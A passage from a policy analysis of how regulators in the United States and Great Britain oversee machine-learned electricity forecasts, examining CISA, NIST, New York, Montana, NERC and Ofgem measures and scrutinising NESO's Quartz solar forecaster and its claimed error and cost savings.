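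CISA recommends logging the AI system's inputs and outputs so that the company can trace the system's decisions later. It also recommends that companies define who is responsible for developing, running and maintaining the AI, partly to avoid confusion over liability after an incident. It suggests that vendors tell customers when they find signs that the AI can give improper advice, which CIP-013 does not require. An operator can write this duty into its contract, and would then have a claim against a vendor that, for example, knew its model was faulty in severe cold and did not disclose it.

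CISA holds people ultimately responsible for physical safety and recommends limits on AI that controls equipment without a person in the loop. Dispatchers can change most load forecasts, so a person is already in the loop. But CISA also warns that people who depend on AI can lose the skill to work without it and can miss information that the AI missed. A dispatcher who has accepted the model's forecast every day for two years may be poorly prepared to reject it during a storm. Explanation tools may help, though CISA considers it an open question whether they are good enough for this work.

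CISA acknowledges that international technical standards for AI mostly suit office computing. The three standards it cites concern cybersecurity. They could help protect forecasts from data tampering, but they do not specify how large an under-forecast an operator should accept on the coldest day of the year.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on more specific advice. In April 2026, *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) outlined a plan to apply NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework to critical infrastructure. The existing framework recommends showing that a system is valid and reliable, and documenting how far its results hold beyond the conditions in which it was developed. A load forecaster trained on mild winters should therefore come with a warning that its results may not hold in severe winters.

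The April document is a concept note, so companies do not yet have a finished profile. According to ANSI's *NIST to Develop of Profile for Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure* (2026), NIST has invited outsiders to join a group that will comment on drafts and suggest standards. Grid operators could use the group to ask for stress tests on extreme weather. Without such specific tests, the profile may add little to what NIST and CISA already recommend.

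### New York asks utilities what they use

On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission, which regulates the state's utilities, opened an inquiry into AI at gas, water and electric companies. Walton (2026) reported in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’* that the commission was concerned about a "growing dependency" on AI. The first stage of the inquiry is closer to an inventory than to the audit described in the headline.

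New York utilities must report twice a year on how they use AI and what kind of model they use, such as classical machine learning or generative AI, according to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026). The first reports were due within 60 days, by mid-November. The commission ordered the reports to find out what utilities were doing, so its warning is not a finding that any particular model had failed.

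The commission's chair, Rory Christian, said that some of the technology had already benefited New Yorkers but that "any new tools come with risks". Dennis DiBari, of the state's Department of Public Service, described the use of AI in critical infrastructure as a threat that had not existed a few years earlier. That is too strong for forecasting, since ISO New England has used neural networks for more than 20 years. It is a fairer description of generative AI, which can fabricate information. That risk was one of the concerns behind the order.

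National Grid, one of the affected utilities, said it was reviewing the inquiry and would provide the inventory. It also pointed to its policies on customer data and regulatory compliance, but those policies don't show whether its models are accurate.

*New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (King, 2026) lists outage modelling, inspections and customer service among the current uses. Outage models are a good reason for a state to look beyond NERC's standards, which mostly exclude the local lines that serve homes. Suppose a model predicts 200 faults from a storm, and a utility calls in 25 crews who can each repair four a day, expecting to finish in two days. If the storm causes 600 faults and no more crews are available, repairs take six days. Customers could wait four extra days because of a bad forecast, without any violation of a NERC standard.

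The inquiry may miss the forecasts used to decide which of New York's large power plants run. Those forecasts come from the New York Independent System Operator, which FERC regulates, so an inventory of utilities' models would not necessarily include them. The state could end up with a detailed list of chatbots and outage models but no information about the forecasts that most influence its electricity supply.

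The type of model is also a poor guide to risk. A simple learned model that decides where to send repair crews may need more scrutiny than a generative model that drafts emails. The reports would be more useful if utilities also had to state which decision each model affects, the model's largest recent error, who can override it and what the utility would use instead. Because the reports are due every six months, the commission could compare the answers and notice when a utility stops keeping a fallback.

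### Montana requires a policy, but no test

Montana's rule is part of its Right to Compute Act, whose main purpose is to limit government restrictions on computing. The governor signed the act on 16 April 2025 (Montana Free Press, *2025 Capitol Tracker*, 2025). *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (Montana Code Annotated, 2025) requires the deployer to develop a reasonable risk management policy when a "critical artificial intelligence system" controls critical infrastructure "in whole or in part". The deployer must consider NIST's framework, an international standard or another recognised framework when developing the policy.

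A learned forecaster is an AI system under the Act, because Montana Code Annotated's *Definitions* include machine-learned systems that produce predictions. It is harder to argue that the forecaster controls anything. A load forecast that a dispatcher can change only informs control of the grid, but if software uses a wind forecast to set plants' output automatically, the forecast at least partly controls those plants. As with the EU's draft guidelines, whether the rule covers a model could depend on what the operator connects it to.

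The deployer has to write the policy after it deploys the system, although the best time to discover that a model fails in severe cold is before anyone relies on it. The section also sets no deadline, test or penalty.

A plan prepared under federal requirements counts as compliance. A utility registered with NERC already has several such plans, for emergencies and for supplier security, and the section does not expressly require the federal plan to mention AI. A utility could therefore reasonably argue that it complied before it installed its first model, though a court might reject that argument if the plan has nothing to do with the AI system.

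The Montana Legislature's *SB 212* (2025) was much stricter as introduced. It would have required deployers to review and test their policy every year, and the policy would have had to include a fallback and a plan for running the facility without AI. MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* reports that legislators also removed a requirement that deployers be able to disable the AI's control and return to human control within a reasonable time.

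For a forecasting model, the loss of the fallback test matters more than the loss of the shutdown duty. It is easier to stop using a forecast than to have a decent replacement ready, and an annual test might have shown before a storm whether the operator had one.

The weak rule may still matter in a lawsuit or an investigation. A utility that promised in its written policy to test its models each winter will struggle to explain why it did not. Montana deployers must consider the latest version of NIST's framework or an alternative, so NIST's finished profile could also affect what counts as "reasonable" and give voluntary federal advice some indirect legal force.

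### Are duties on the operator enough?

Most of the AI-specific documents are either voluntary or ask for paperwork.

| Document | Legal force | What it asks of a forecasting model |
|---|---|---|
| NERC standards | Binding on registered organisations, with penalties | No accuracy test |
| NERC white paper | Advice | Validation, oversight and fallback |
| CISA principles | Advice | Staged testing, logs and a threshold for fallback |
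| NIST profile | Voluntary, still in preparation | Not yet settled |
| New York order | Binding on utilities | Regular reports on use and type of model |
| Montana law | Binding on some deployers | A risk policy, if the model helps control infrastructure |

There is a good case for leaving the choice of model to the operator, which knows its own load, bears the consequences, and can replace a method without asking a regulator. Regulators would also struggle to keep a detailed rule up to date. For example, a 2005 rule on how to validate a regression would be of limited use for seven models that retrain every morning. Because the duty applies to every tool, an operator cannot avoid it by claiming that its model is not AI.

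This approach can miss bad forecasts when the outcome is good. In December 2022, PJM had a good balancing record despite a bad forecast because reserves, imports and emergency measures made up the difference. The next operator to make such an error may have fewer of these resources.

Severe failures are also too rare for an audit to catch reliably. Suppose a model has a 10% chance each year of missing badly enough to exhaust the reserve. The chance that a three-year audit period contains no such miss is

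$$0.9^3 \approx 73\%.$$

An auditor who looked only at outcomes would see nothing wrong in almost three out of four periods. Testing the model on past extreme days could expose the weakness in an afternoon.

NERC enforces the CIP standards, which are technology-neutral, without waiting for a blackout, so the critics' complaint that such rules act only after a failure is too broad. NERC could do the same for forecasts by extending the approach of TOP-010 to balancing authorities' day-ahead forecasts. Each operator would have to set accuracy criteria, test every model against them on extreme days, and record what it will do when the model fails. The rule would apply equally to a neural network, a regression and a dispatcher's estimate.

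If a NERC standard for load forecasts lets operators choose their own criteria, some will choose easy ones. NERC could prevent this by requiring operators to report their largest under-forecast alongside the reserve they held at the time. It should not set a single maximum error, because a small operator with strong connections to its neighbours can tolerate a larger percentage error than an isolated one. A fixed limit might also encourage operators to forecast too much load.

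A NERC standard for machine-learned forecasts would probably take years to adopt. NERC's standards normally need a two-thirds vote in a weighted ballot of the industry, including the companies that would have to comply. FERC can order NERC to address a subject, as it did in October 2023 when it called for standards on validating electrical models of solar, wind and battery plants. The joint inquiry into Winter Storm Elliott gave FERC plenty of evidence that load forecasts can fail in severe cold. Until then, a state commission can ask the utilities it regulates for the results of stress tests on their forecasts, and an operator's board can ask for them at any time.

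## Great Britain: a solar forecaster in the control room and the regulator's guidance

In Great Britain, as in the United States, the system operator chooses its own forecasting model. The National Energy System Operator (NESO), a public body, now uses a machine-learned model to forecast solar output and has published more about the model's testing than most operators do. According to an independent review for the government, the model halves errors and saves £30 million a year, but whether errors are halved depends on which ones are counted, and the savings figure is a projection from a back-test. The energy regulator, Ofgem, holds users accountable for the AI they rely on, but its guidance sets no accuracy standard for forecasts.

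### From clouds to megawatts

Britain has about a million solar installations, and NESO sees the output of most of them only as a fall in the load on its grid. If cloud arrives an hour earlier than forecast, that load rises and other plants have to generate more. NESO therefore keeps some plants running below full output. According to the Smarter Networks Portal, a public register of innovation projects, the solar project began as an attempt to reduce this reserve.

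Open Climate Fix, a non-profit company, developed the forecaster, Quartz Solar, with NESO from 2021. According to NESO's *NIA Project Close Down Report Document* (2026), it uses weather forecasts from the UK Met Office and, in later versions, ECMWF. It also uses satellite images of clouds, live readings from individual solar installations, and estimates from a service called PVLive of output at each grid supply point, where the national grid feeds a local network.

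For the first six hours, a neural network called PVNet predicts the output at each grid supply point, and the software adds these up to get the national total. From eight to 36 hours ahead, boosted trees predict the national total directly. Between six and eight hours, the software blends the two forecasts. This division makes sense because a picture of the present clouds is little help in predicting tomorrow's.

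The "actual" output used to score the forecast is also an estimate, because not all rooftop solar panels are metered. The project team found that PVLive's national figure did not equal the sum of its regional figures. A model trained on these estimates may learn their quirks, which would give it a scoring advantage over an older forecast that had not learned them.

### The trial on 2021 data

The project team trained its models on data from 2020 and tested them on 2021. Holding out a whole later year is a sound design. For forecasts up to two hours ahead, NESO's existing model had a mean absolute error of 650 MW, and the best new one had an error of 233 MW:

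$$\frac{650}{233} \approx 2.8, \qquad 1 - \frac{233}{650} \approx 64\%.$$

Krasucka (2022), in *Six Months into the Nowcasting Project Our Results Are Highly Promising*, reported that Open Climate Fix's solar forecast was 2.8 times more accurate than NESO's. More than three years later, Open Climate Fix repeated the figure in *National Energy System Operator adopts AI solar forecasting to save £30m* (2025), which announced the model's use in the control room. The figure describes the model in the first trial. The current model is better, but NESO's own forecast may have improved too.

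The gain is smaller over longer periods.

| Lead time | Improvement | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2 hours | 64% lower average error | NESO's forecast in 2021 |
| Up to 8 hours | About 40% | NESO's two existing forecasts |
| 4 to 8 hours | About 30% | Open Climate Fix's earlier model |

NESO aimed to improve day-ahead forecasts by a further 10%, but its close-down report gives no result for this target. The omission matters because slow-starting plants need their instructions the day before.

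The trial also had two weaknesses. The team ran thousands of experiments in the first phase and then reused the test year, 2021, in the second, when the error fell from 233 MW to 190 MW. Some of that improvement may come from choosing models that happened to suit that year. The close-down report compares the new models with NESO's forecasts and earlier Open Climate Fix models, but not with a simple baseline. For forecasts two hours ahead, a good baseline would assume that cloud cover stays the same and adjust only for the height of the sun. Without that comparison, it is unclear how much of the gain came from machine learning and how much from live data that the old forecast lacked.

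### Where the halving comes from

The review's claim reached the public through reports such as Xinhua's *Britain looks to AI to advance clean energy transition* (2026), which states that Open Climate Fix halved NESO's solar forecasting errors. Open Climate Fix itself claimed only to have halved *large* errors. pv magazine's *AI powered solar forecasting helps UK grid operator reduce balancing costs* (2025), published a day after the announcement, had already omitted that qualification.

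NESO's figures do not quite match either version. By the end of the project's third phase, the average error was 38% below that of one existing forecast and 39% below that of the other. Errors of 1 GW occurred on 23% of days (about 84 a year) with the older forecast and on 5% (about 18 a year) with Quartz, a drop of 78%. "Halved" therefore overstates the improvement in the average error and understates the improvement in the largest errors. NESO does report one halving, but it is between Open Climate Fix's first and second sets of regional forecasts.

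The fall in 1 GW errors is the most useful of these results. An operator can usually absorb a 200 MW error without noticing, but a sudden loss of 1 GW of solar output is like losing a large power station.

### Where the £30 million comes from

The £30 million depends on a second set of learned models, which calculate how much reserve NESO should hold. The Smith Institute, a mathematical consultancy, built them from boosted trees as an alternative to NESO's fixed reserve levels. In *Dynamic Reserve Setting*, Kalair (2024) then tested whether Quartz's forecasts would improve the models.

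Three of the six models were for upward reserve, which covers a shortage of power, and three were for downward reserve, which covers a surplus. Each upward model was meant to recommend enough reserve for 99.7% of half-hours, leaving a shortfall in 0.3%. The table shows the results when Kalair replaced NESO's national solar forecast with Quartz's forecast and its range of probable outcomes.

| Upward reserve model | Reserve saved | Shortfalls before | Shortfalls after |
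|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours ahead | 85 MW | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| 11:00 the day before | 98 MW | 1.1% | 1.3% |
| 8:00 the day before | Model did not select Quartz | 0.8% | – |

The three downward models needed slightly more reserve with Quartz, by 9 to 51 MW, and their risk did not change.

NESO used a saving of "up to 96 MW" per half-hour to estimate a benefit of up to £30 million a year. Spread over 8,760 hours, that implies a price of

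$$\frac{\text{£}30{,}000{,}000}{96 \times 8{,}760} \approx \text{£}36$$

for each megawatt of reserve held for an hour. The price is plausible, but the estimate assumes that something close to the best of the six results applies all year. In Open Climate Fix's announcement, "up to" became "at least", and the saving moved from reserve to "imbalance costs".

Part of the saving came from accepting more shortfalls, which any operator can do to save reserve, even without a better forecast. A year has 17,520 half-hours, so an increase in shortfalls from 1.1% to 1.3% means about 35 more half-hours in which the recommended reserve would have been too small.

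Another of Kalair's tests casts more doubt on the figure. Removing all the solar inputs from the 11:00 model saved 81 MW and raised shortfalls only to 1.2%. That model depends mainly on time of day, season and wind, and Kalair says that changing its national solar forecast in a sense just adds or removes noise. Much of the 98 MW may therefore be noise. Kalair still saw some value in Quartz's range of outcomes, since the single-number forecasts did worse overall, and recommended that NESO look for solar forecasts that include a measure of uncertainty.

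NESO's second estimate is over £40 million a year, based on a rule of thumb that cutting the demand forecast error by 10 MW saves about £20 million. Quartz cut that error by 8%, which NESO describes as "many tens of MW". But by the same rule, £40 million corresponds to a cut of only 20 MW, and a 50 MW cut would save £100 million. This wide range suggests that the rule is too crude to estimate Quartz's savings.

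Neither estimate compares NESO's actual spending before and after it adopted Quartz, although the project's success criteria included a measured change in balancing costs. This would be hard to measure because gas prices and solar capacity changed over the same years. The decision to use Quartz does not depend on a precise figure, because the project's three extensions cost £538,500 in total and even a tenth of the claimed saving would pay for them within a few months.

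### How staff use the forecast

For more than two years, one of the large screens in NESO's control room displayed the Quartz forecast, and engineers consulted it daily. This resembled shadow running, except that engineers could act on the forecast. By November 2025, NESO had integrated it into its operations, from day-ahead scheduling to real-time control. NESO's *How solar is providing secure, clean and affordable energy to Great Britain* confirms that staff also use the forecast to decide how much reserve to hold.

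The engineers see a range of outcomes as well as a single forecast. Early versions of the display took 20 seconds to respond to a query, and the final version takes less than one second. The speed matters because an engineer in a hurry will probably go back to the old forecast if the new one is slow.

NESO openly describes what went wrong during development. Parts of the code broke on a leap day. One bug made the software give different results depending on whether it ran on one processor or several, which would make it hard for an investigator to reproduce a past forecast. High staff turnover in NESO's forecasting team disrupted communication with the developers.

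The service was available more than 99.5% of the time, so it could be missing for up to 44 hours a year. NESO still has older forecasts to fall back on, but the close-down report contains no rule for when engineers should switch to them. Such a rule is more important when a forecast arrives on time and looks wrong than when it is missing, because a missing forecast is obvious.

Open Climate Fix's forecaster is open and documented, which helps with assurance because a university or a critic could rerun it on days that NESO did not choose. NESO's published evidence is less helpful in one respect, because the close-down report has a disclaimer saying that readers should not rely on its contents and excluding liability even for negligence. The wording is probably standard, but assurance is meant to give other people evidence they can rely on.

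Eight energy traders and smart-home companies also use Quartz. It should improve their forecasts, but if it misses a bank of cloud, they will have bought too little power for the same half-hour in which NESO underestimated load.

### Judging NESO on its accuracy

Under the incentive scheme that began in 2021, Ofgem judged the operator's forecasting by comparing the average errors of its day-ahead demand and wind forecasts with benchmarks based on past performance. Solar had no benchmark of its own, so a better solar forecast counted only through its effect on the demand forecast.

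A benchmark based on average error can hide large errors on the days that matter most, because a single half-hour barely changes the average. Watt-Logic's *energy security threats manifest* (2026), a post on an energy consultant's blog, compared NESO's half-hourly demand forecasts with actual demand from November 2024 to the start of December 2025. The average error was 675 MW, but the largest was 4,931 MW, more than seven times as big.

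Watt-Logic also found that the measured error depends on whose record of demand is used. NESO's figures for 25 and 26 December 2024 differed from the market's official data by almost 6 GW in some half-hours. The largest error rose to 5,712 MW when measured against the official data. A regulator that wants to hold an operator to an accuracy target therefore has to decide beforehand which record to measure against.

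### What is guidance and what is a duty

Ofgem published the second edition of its AI guidance, *Ethical AI use in the energy sector (version 2)*, in May 2026, a year after the first. The guidance covers suppliers, network companies, AI developers and others in the sector. Its examples of forecasting include predicting renewable output from detailed weather data and satellite images, which describes Quartz well. The EU's draft guidelines would probably leave such a forecast outside the high-risk rules. Ofgem's guidance is not binding, but it applies to the forecast regardless, because Ofgem does not sort AI into legal classes.

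Ofgem says that organisations are "accountable for the consequences of AI use" and cannot outsource this accountability. If Quartz fails, NESO has to answer to Ofgem even if the fault lies in Open Climate Fix's code. Ofgem recommends that contracts state clearly who is liable for what, so NESO might recover some money from a supplier.

| What Ofgem describes | Status |
|---|---|
| Use AI forecasts together with traditional models | Guidance |
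| Test the system, study how it could fail and watch for drift | Guidance |
| Keep records that explain the basis of AI decisions | Guidance |
| Comply with licence conditions and industry codes | Duty on licence holders |
| Obey the rules on wholesale market conduct | Duty on market participants |
| Protect network and information systems | Duty on designated operators of essential services |

The duties apply whether or not a company uses AI, and Ofgem warns that using AI neither excuses nor mitigates a breach. Ofgem can fine a company up to 10% of its turnover. But the licence duties it gives as examples cover matters such as treating customers fairly, not accurate forecasting. A poor forecast would therefore lead to a penalty only if it caused a breach of another duty, much as under NERC's standards. A fine would also be an odd incentive for NESO, which has no private shareholders to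 bear it.

Guidance can still influence a case, because Ofgem may consider whether a company followed AI standards and frameworks when it assesses compliance with legal duties. After a failure, a company that ignored the advice on testing would find it harder to justify its conduct than one that followed it.

Ofgem prefers this approach because detailed rules would have to cover every eventuality in a fast-changing technology. That is a fair objection to rules about how to build a model, but not to every rule about results. For example, AEMO's accuracy test for self-forecasts in Australia would not need rewriting if someone invented a new kind of neural network.

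### Relying on the surrounding system

Ofgem accepts that the uncertainty of an AI component may be difficult or impossible to determine. It therefore tells companies to look at the whole system around the component, including people, other software and physical protection. It expects this system to provide much of the overall reliability.

Quartz shows why this is sensible. After a few years, NESO will know the forecast's average error well, but it cannot test the forecast in every kind of weather. For example, snow might cover solar panels under a clear sky, and a model trained on few such mornings could predict far too much output. NESO does not need to know the exact chance of this if it has enough reserve, an older forecast to compare with and an engineer who checks the actual weather.

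Combining AI with traditional models, as advised, helps less if both use the same Met Office forecast and that forecast misses a bank of fog. Quartz's satellite images and live readings should reduce this problem in forecasts for the next few hours, but they help much less with forecasts for the next day.

Human oversight has similar limits. Ofgem warns against trusting AI too much or too little. It also notes, as CISA does in the United States, that staff may lose skills they no longer practise.

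The surrounding system may also depend on the forecast it is meant to back up. NESO's *Digitalisation Strategy & Action Plan* (2025) lists Dynamic Reserve Setting among the AI tools it is introducing for the control room. If Quartz's range is too narrow on an unusual morning, a reserve model that uses it could recommend too little reserve when the solar forecast is too high.

This effect would probably be small at present. In Kalair's test, Quartz reduced the average recommended reserve by less than 100 MW, because wind and the time of day mattered much more. If solar output fell 2,000 MW below forecast, the solar error would cause most of the shortfall. The effect will grow if solar comes to influence the reserve models more. NESO could limit it by setting a minimum level of reserve that no learned model can reduce.

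### What counts as enough evidence

On 17 June 2026, Ofgem asked companies how they check that their AI works in practice. In *AI assurance* (Ofgem, 2026), a call for input that closed on 12 August, it named five possible gaps:

- Companies differ in how mature and consistent their AI governance and assurance are.
- They do not agree on what evidence is sufficient.
- Few have good ways to monitor AI performance in real time.
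- The quality of their data checks varies.
- They find it hard to fit AI into existing safety and operating procedures.

The second gap is the most important for forecasting. As evidence, NESO could offer a back-test on one year of data, two years of use in the control room and a large fall in 1 GW errors. A reasonable engineer might accept this evidence for a display that staff consult, but ask for more before using the forecast to reduce reserve. The evidence needed depends on the decision, so Ofgem could ask companies to link each test to the decision it supports.

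Ofgem lists stress tests, independent review and incident reports among the possible methods, but it proposed no new requirements. Lucy Yu, the government's AI Champion for Clean Energy, drew on about 80 survey responses and more than 40 interviews for the *Interim AI Adoption Plan* (Yu, 2026). She found that uncertainty about how to test and monitor AI can slow its adoption, because organisations become cautious even when the technology is ready. A clear standard would help these organisations know when they had done enough. But a standard set too early could reward whatever is easy to document, and small developers like Open Climate Fix would find the paperwork harder than large ones.

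Ofgem has since proposed good practice guidance on AI assurance, on which it is consulting in *Approach to AI assurance in the energy sector*. The guidance could establish what good evidence looks like, but companies would still be free to provide less.

Companies can also bring difficult cases to Ofgem's AI Reg Lab, which discusses how existing rules apply to new uses of AI. The lab began as a pilot in February 2025 and has met every four months since October 2025. Ofgem has proposed a technical sandbox, where companies could test AI in a controlled environment before using it on the live system. For forecasting, the sandbox would be most useful if every developer had to test its model on the same set of difficult days, such as days with snow, fog or fast-moving storms.

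### Governing more autonomous systems

Engineers still read the solar forecast and decide how to act on it, but they have less and less time to do so. The number of instructions that NESO's control room issues to balance the grid rose tenfold between December 2023 and June 2025, to more than 200,000, according to the UK government's *Vision for an AI-enabled clean energy system* (2026). Xinhua describes one response, NESO's Grand Optimiser project, in which several digital models would work together to direct power plants and batteries. If software acts on a forecast before an engineer reads it, the engineer's judgement no longer offers much protection against forecast errors.

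Yu's *AI deployment in electricity networks*, the review that credited Quartz with the halved errors, appeared on 8 September 2026. Its four areas of recommendation include clear governance for increasing autonomy and a move to AI-enabled, risk-based operation of the electricity system. These two are linked because a system that runs on probabilities is easier to automate and harder for a person to check.

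Yu's interim plan, from June, describes autonomy as software carrying out certain grid operations automatically, within defined limits and safety frameworks. She warns that autonomy without suitable safety and assurance frameworks creates new risks. She also points out that a better forecast has no value to the system if nobody can act on it, which is a good argument for some automation. If Quartz detects a gap in the clouds ten minutes ahead, software may be able to charge a battery in time when an engineer could not.

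The government's vision, published on the same day as the review, describes the risk that a control-room operator may be formally responsible for decisions by a system that processes thousands of variables a second, but have no realistic way to scrutinise those decisions. To manage this risk, the government suggests considering staged deployment, shadow operation and a gradual transfer of responsibility. It also wants credible fallbacks, including a way to return to less autonomous operation.

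Quartz has already followed the early stages of such a path, from back-testing to display on a screen to routine use. At the next stage, software could adjust a battery's output by up to 50 MW based on the forecast, with an engineer informed afterwards. NESO could raise the limit only after the software had performed well through a winter and a summer, and lower it automatically whenever Quartz and the older forecast disagreed by more than 500 MW. These numbers are illustrative, but someone would have to choose the actual ones and sign for them.

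That person's accountability would differ from an engineer's today. The government expects the question after a failure to change from who made a decision to how the system was set up to make it. The evidence would be the limits, the tests behind them and the record of who approved each change. The government acknowledges that routine software updates can gradually change how the system behaves, so a single test before deployment is not enough.

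Its vision left most of these questions open and asked for evidence by 6 November. The formal response to Yu's review is due in an AI for Clean Energy Strategy, which may include changes to funding, legislation or regulation. The strategy was expected before the end of 2026, according to Yu's interim plan, and had not been published by early December.
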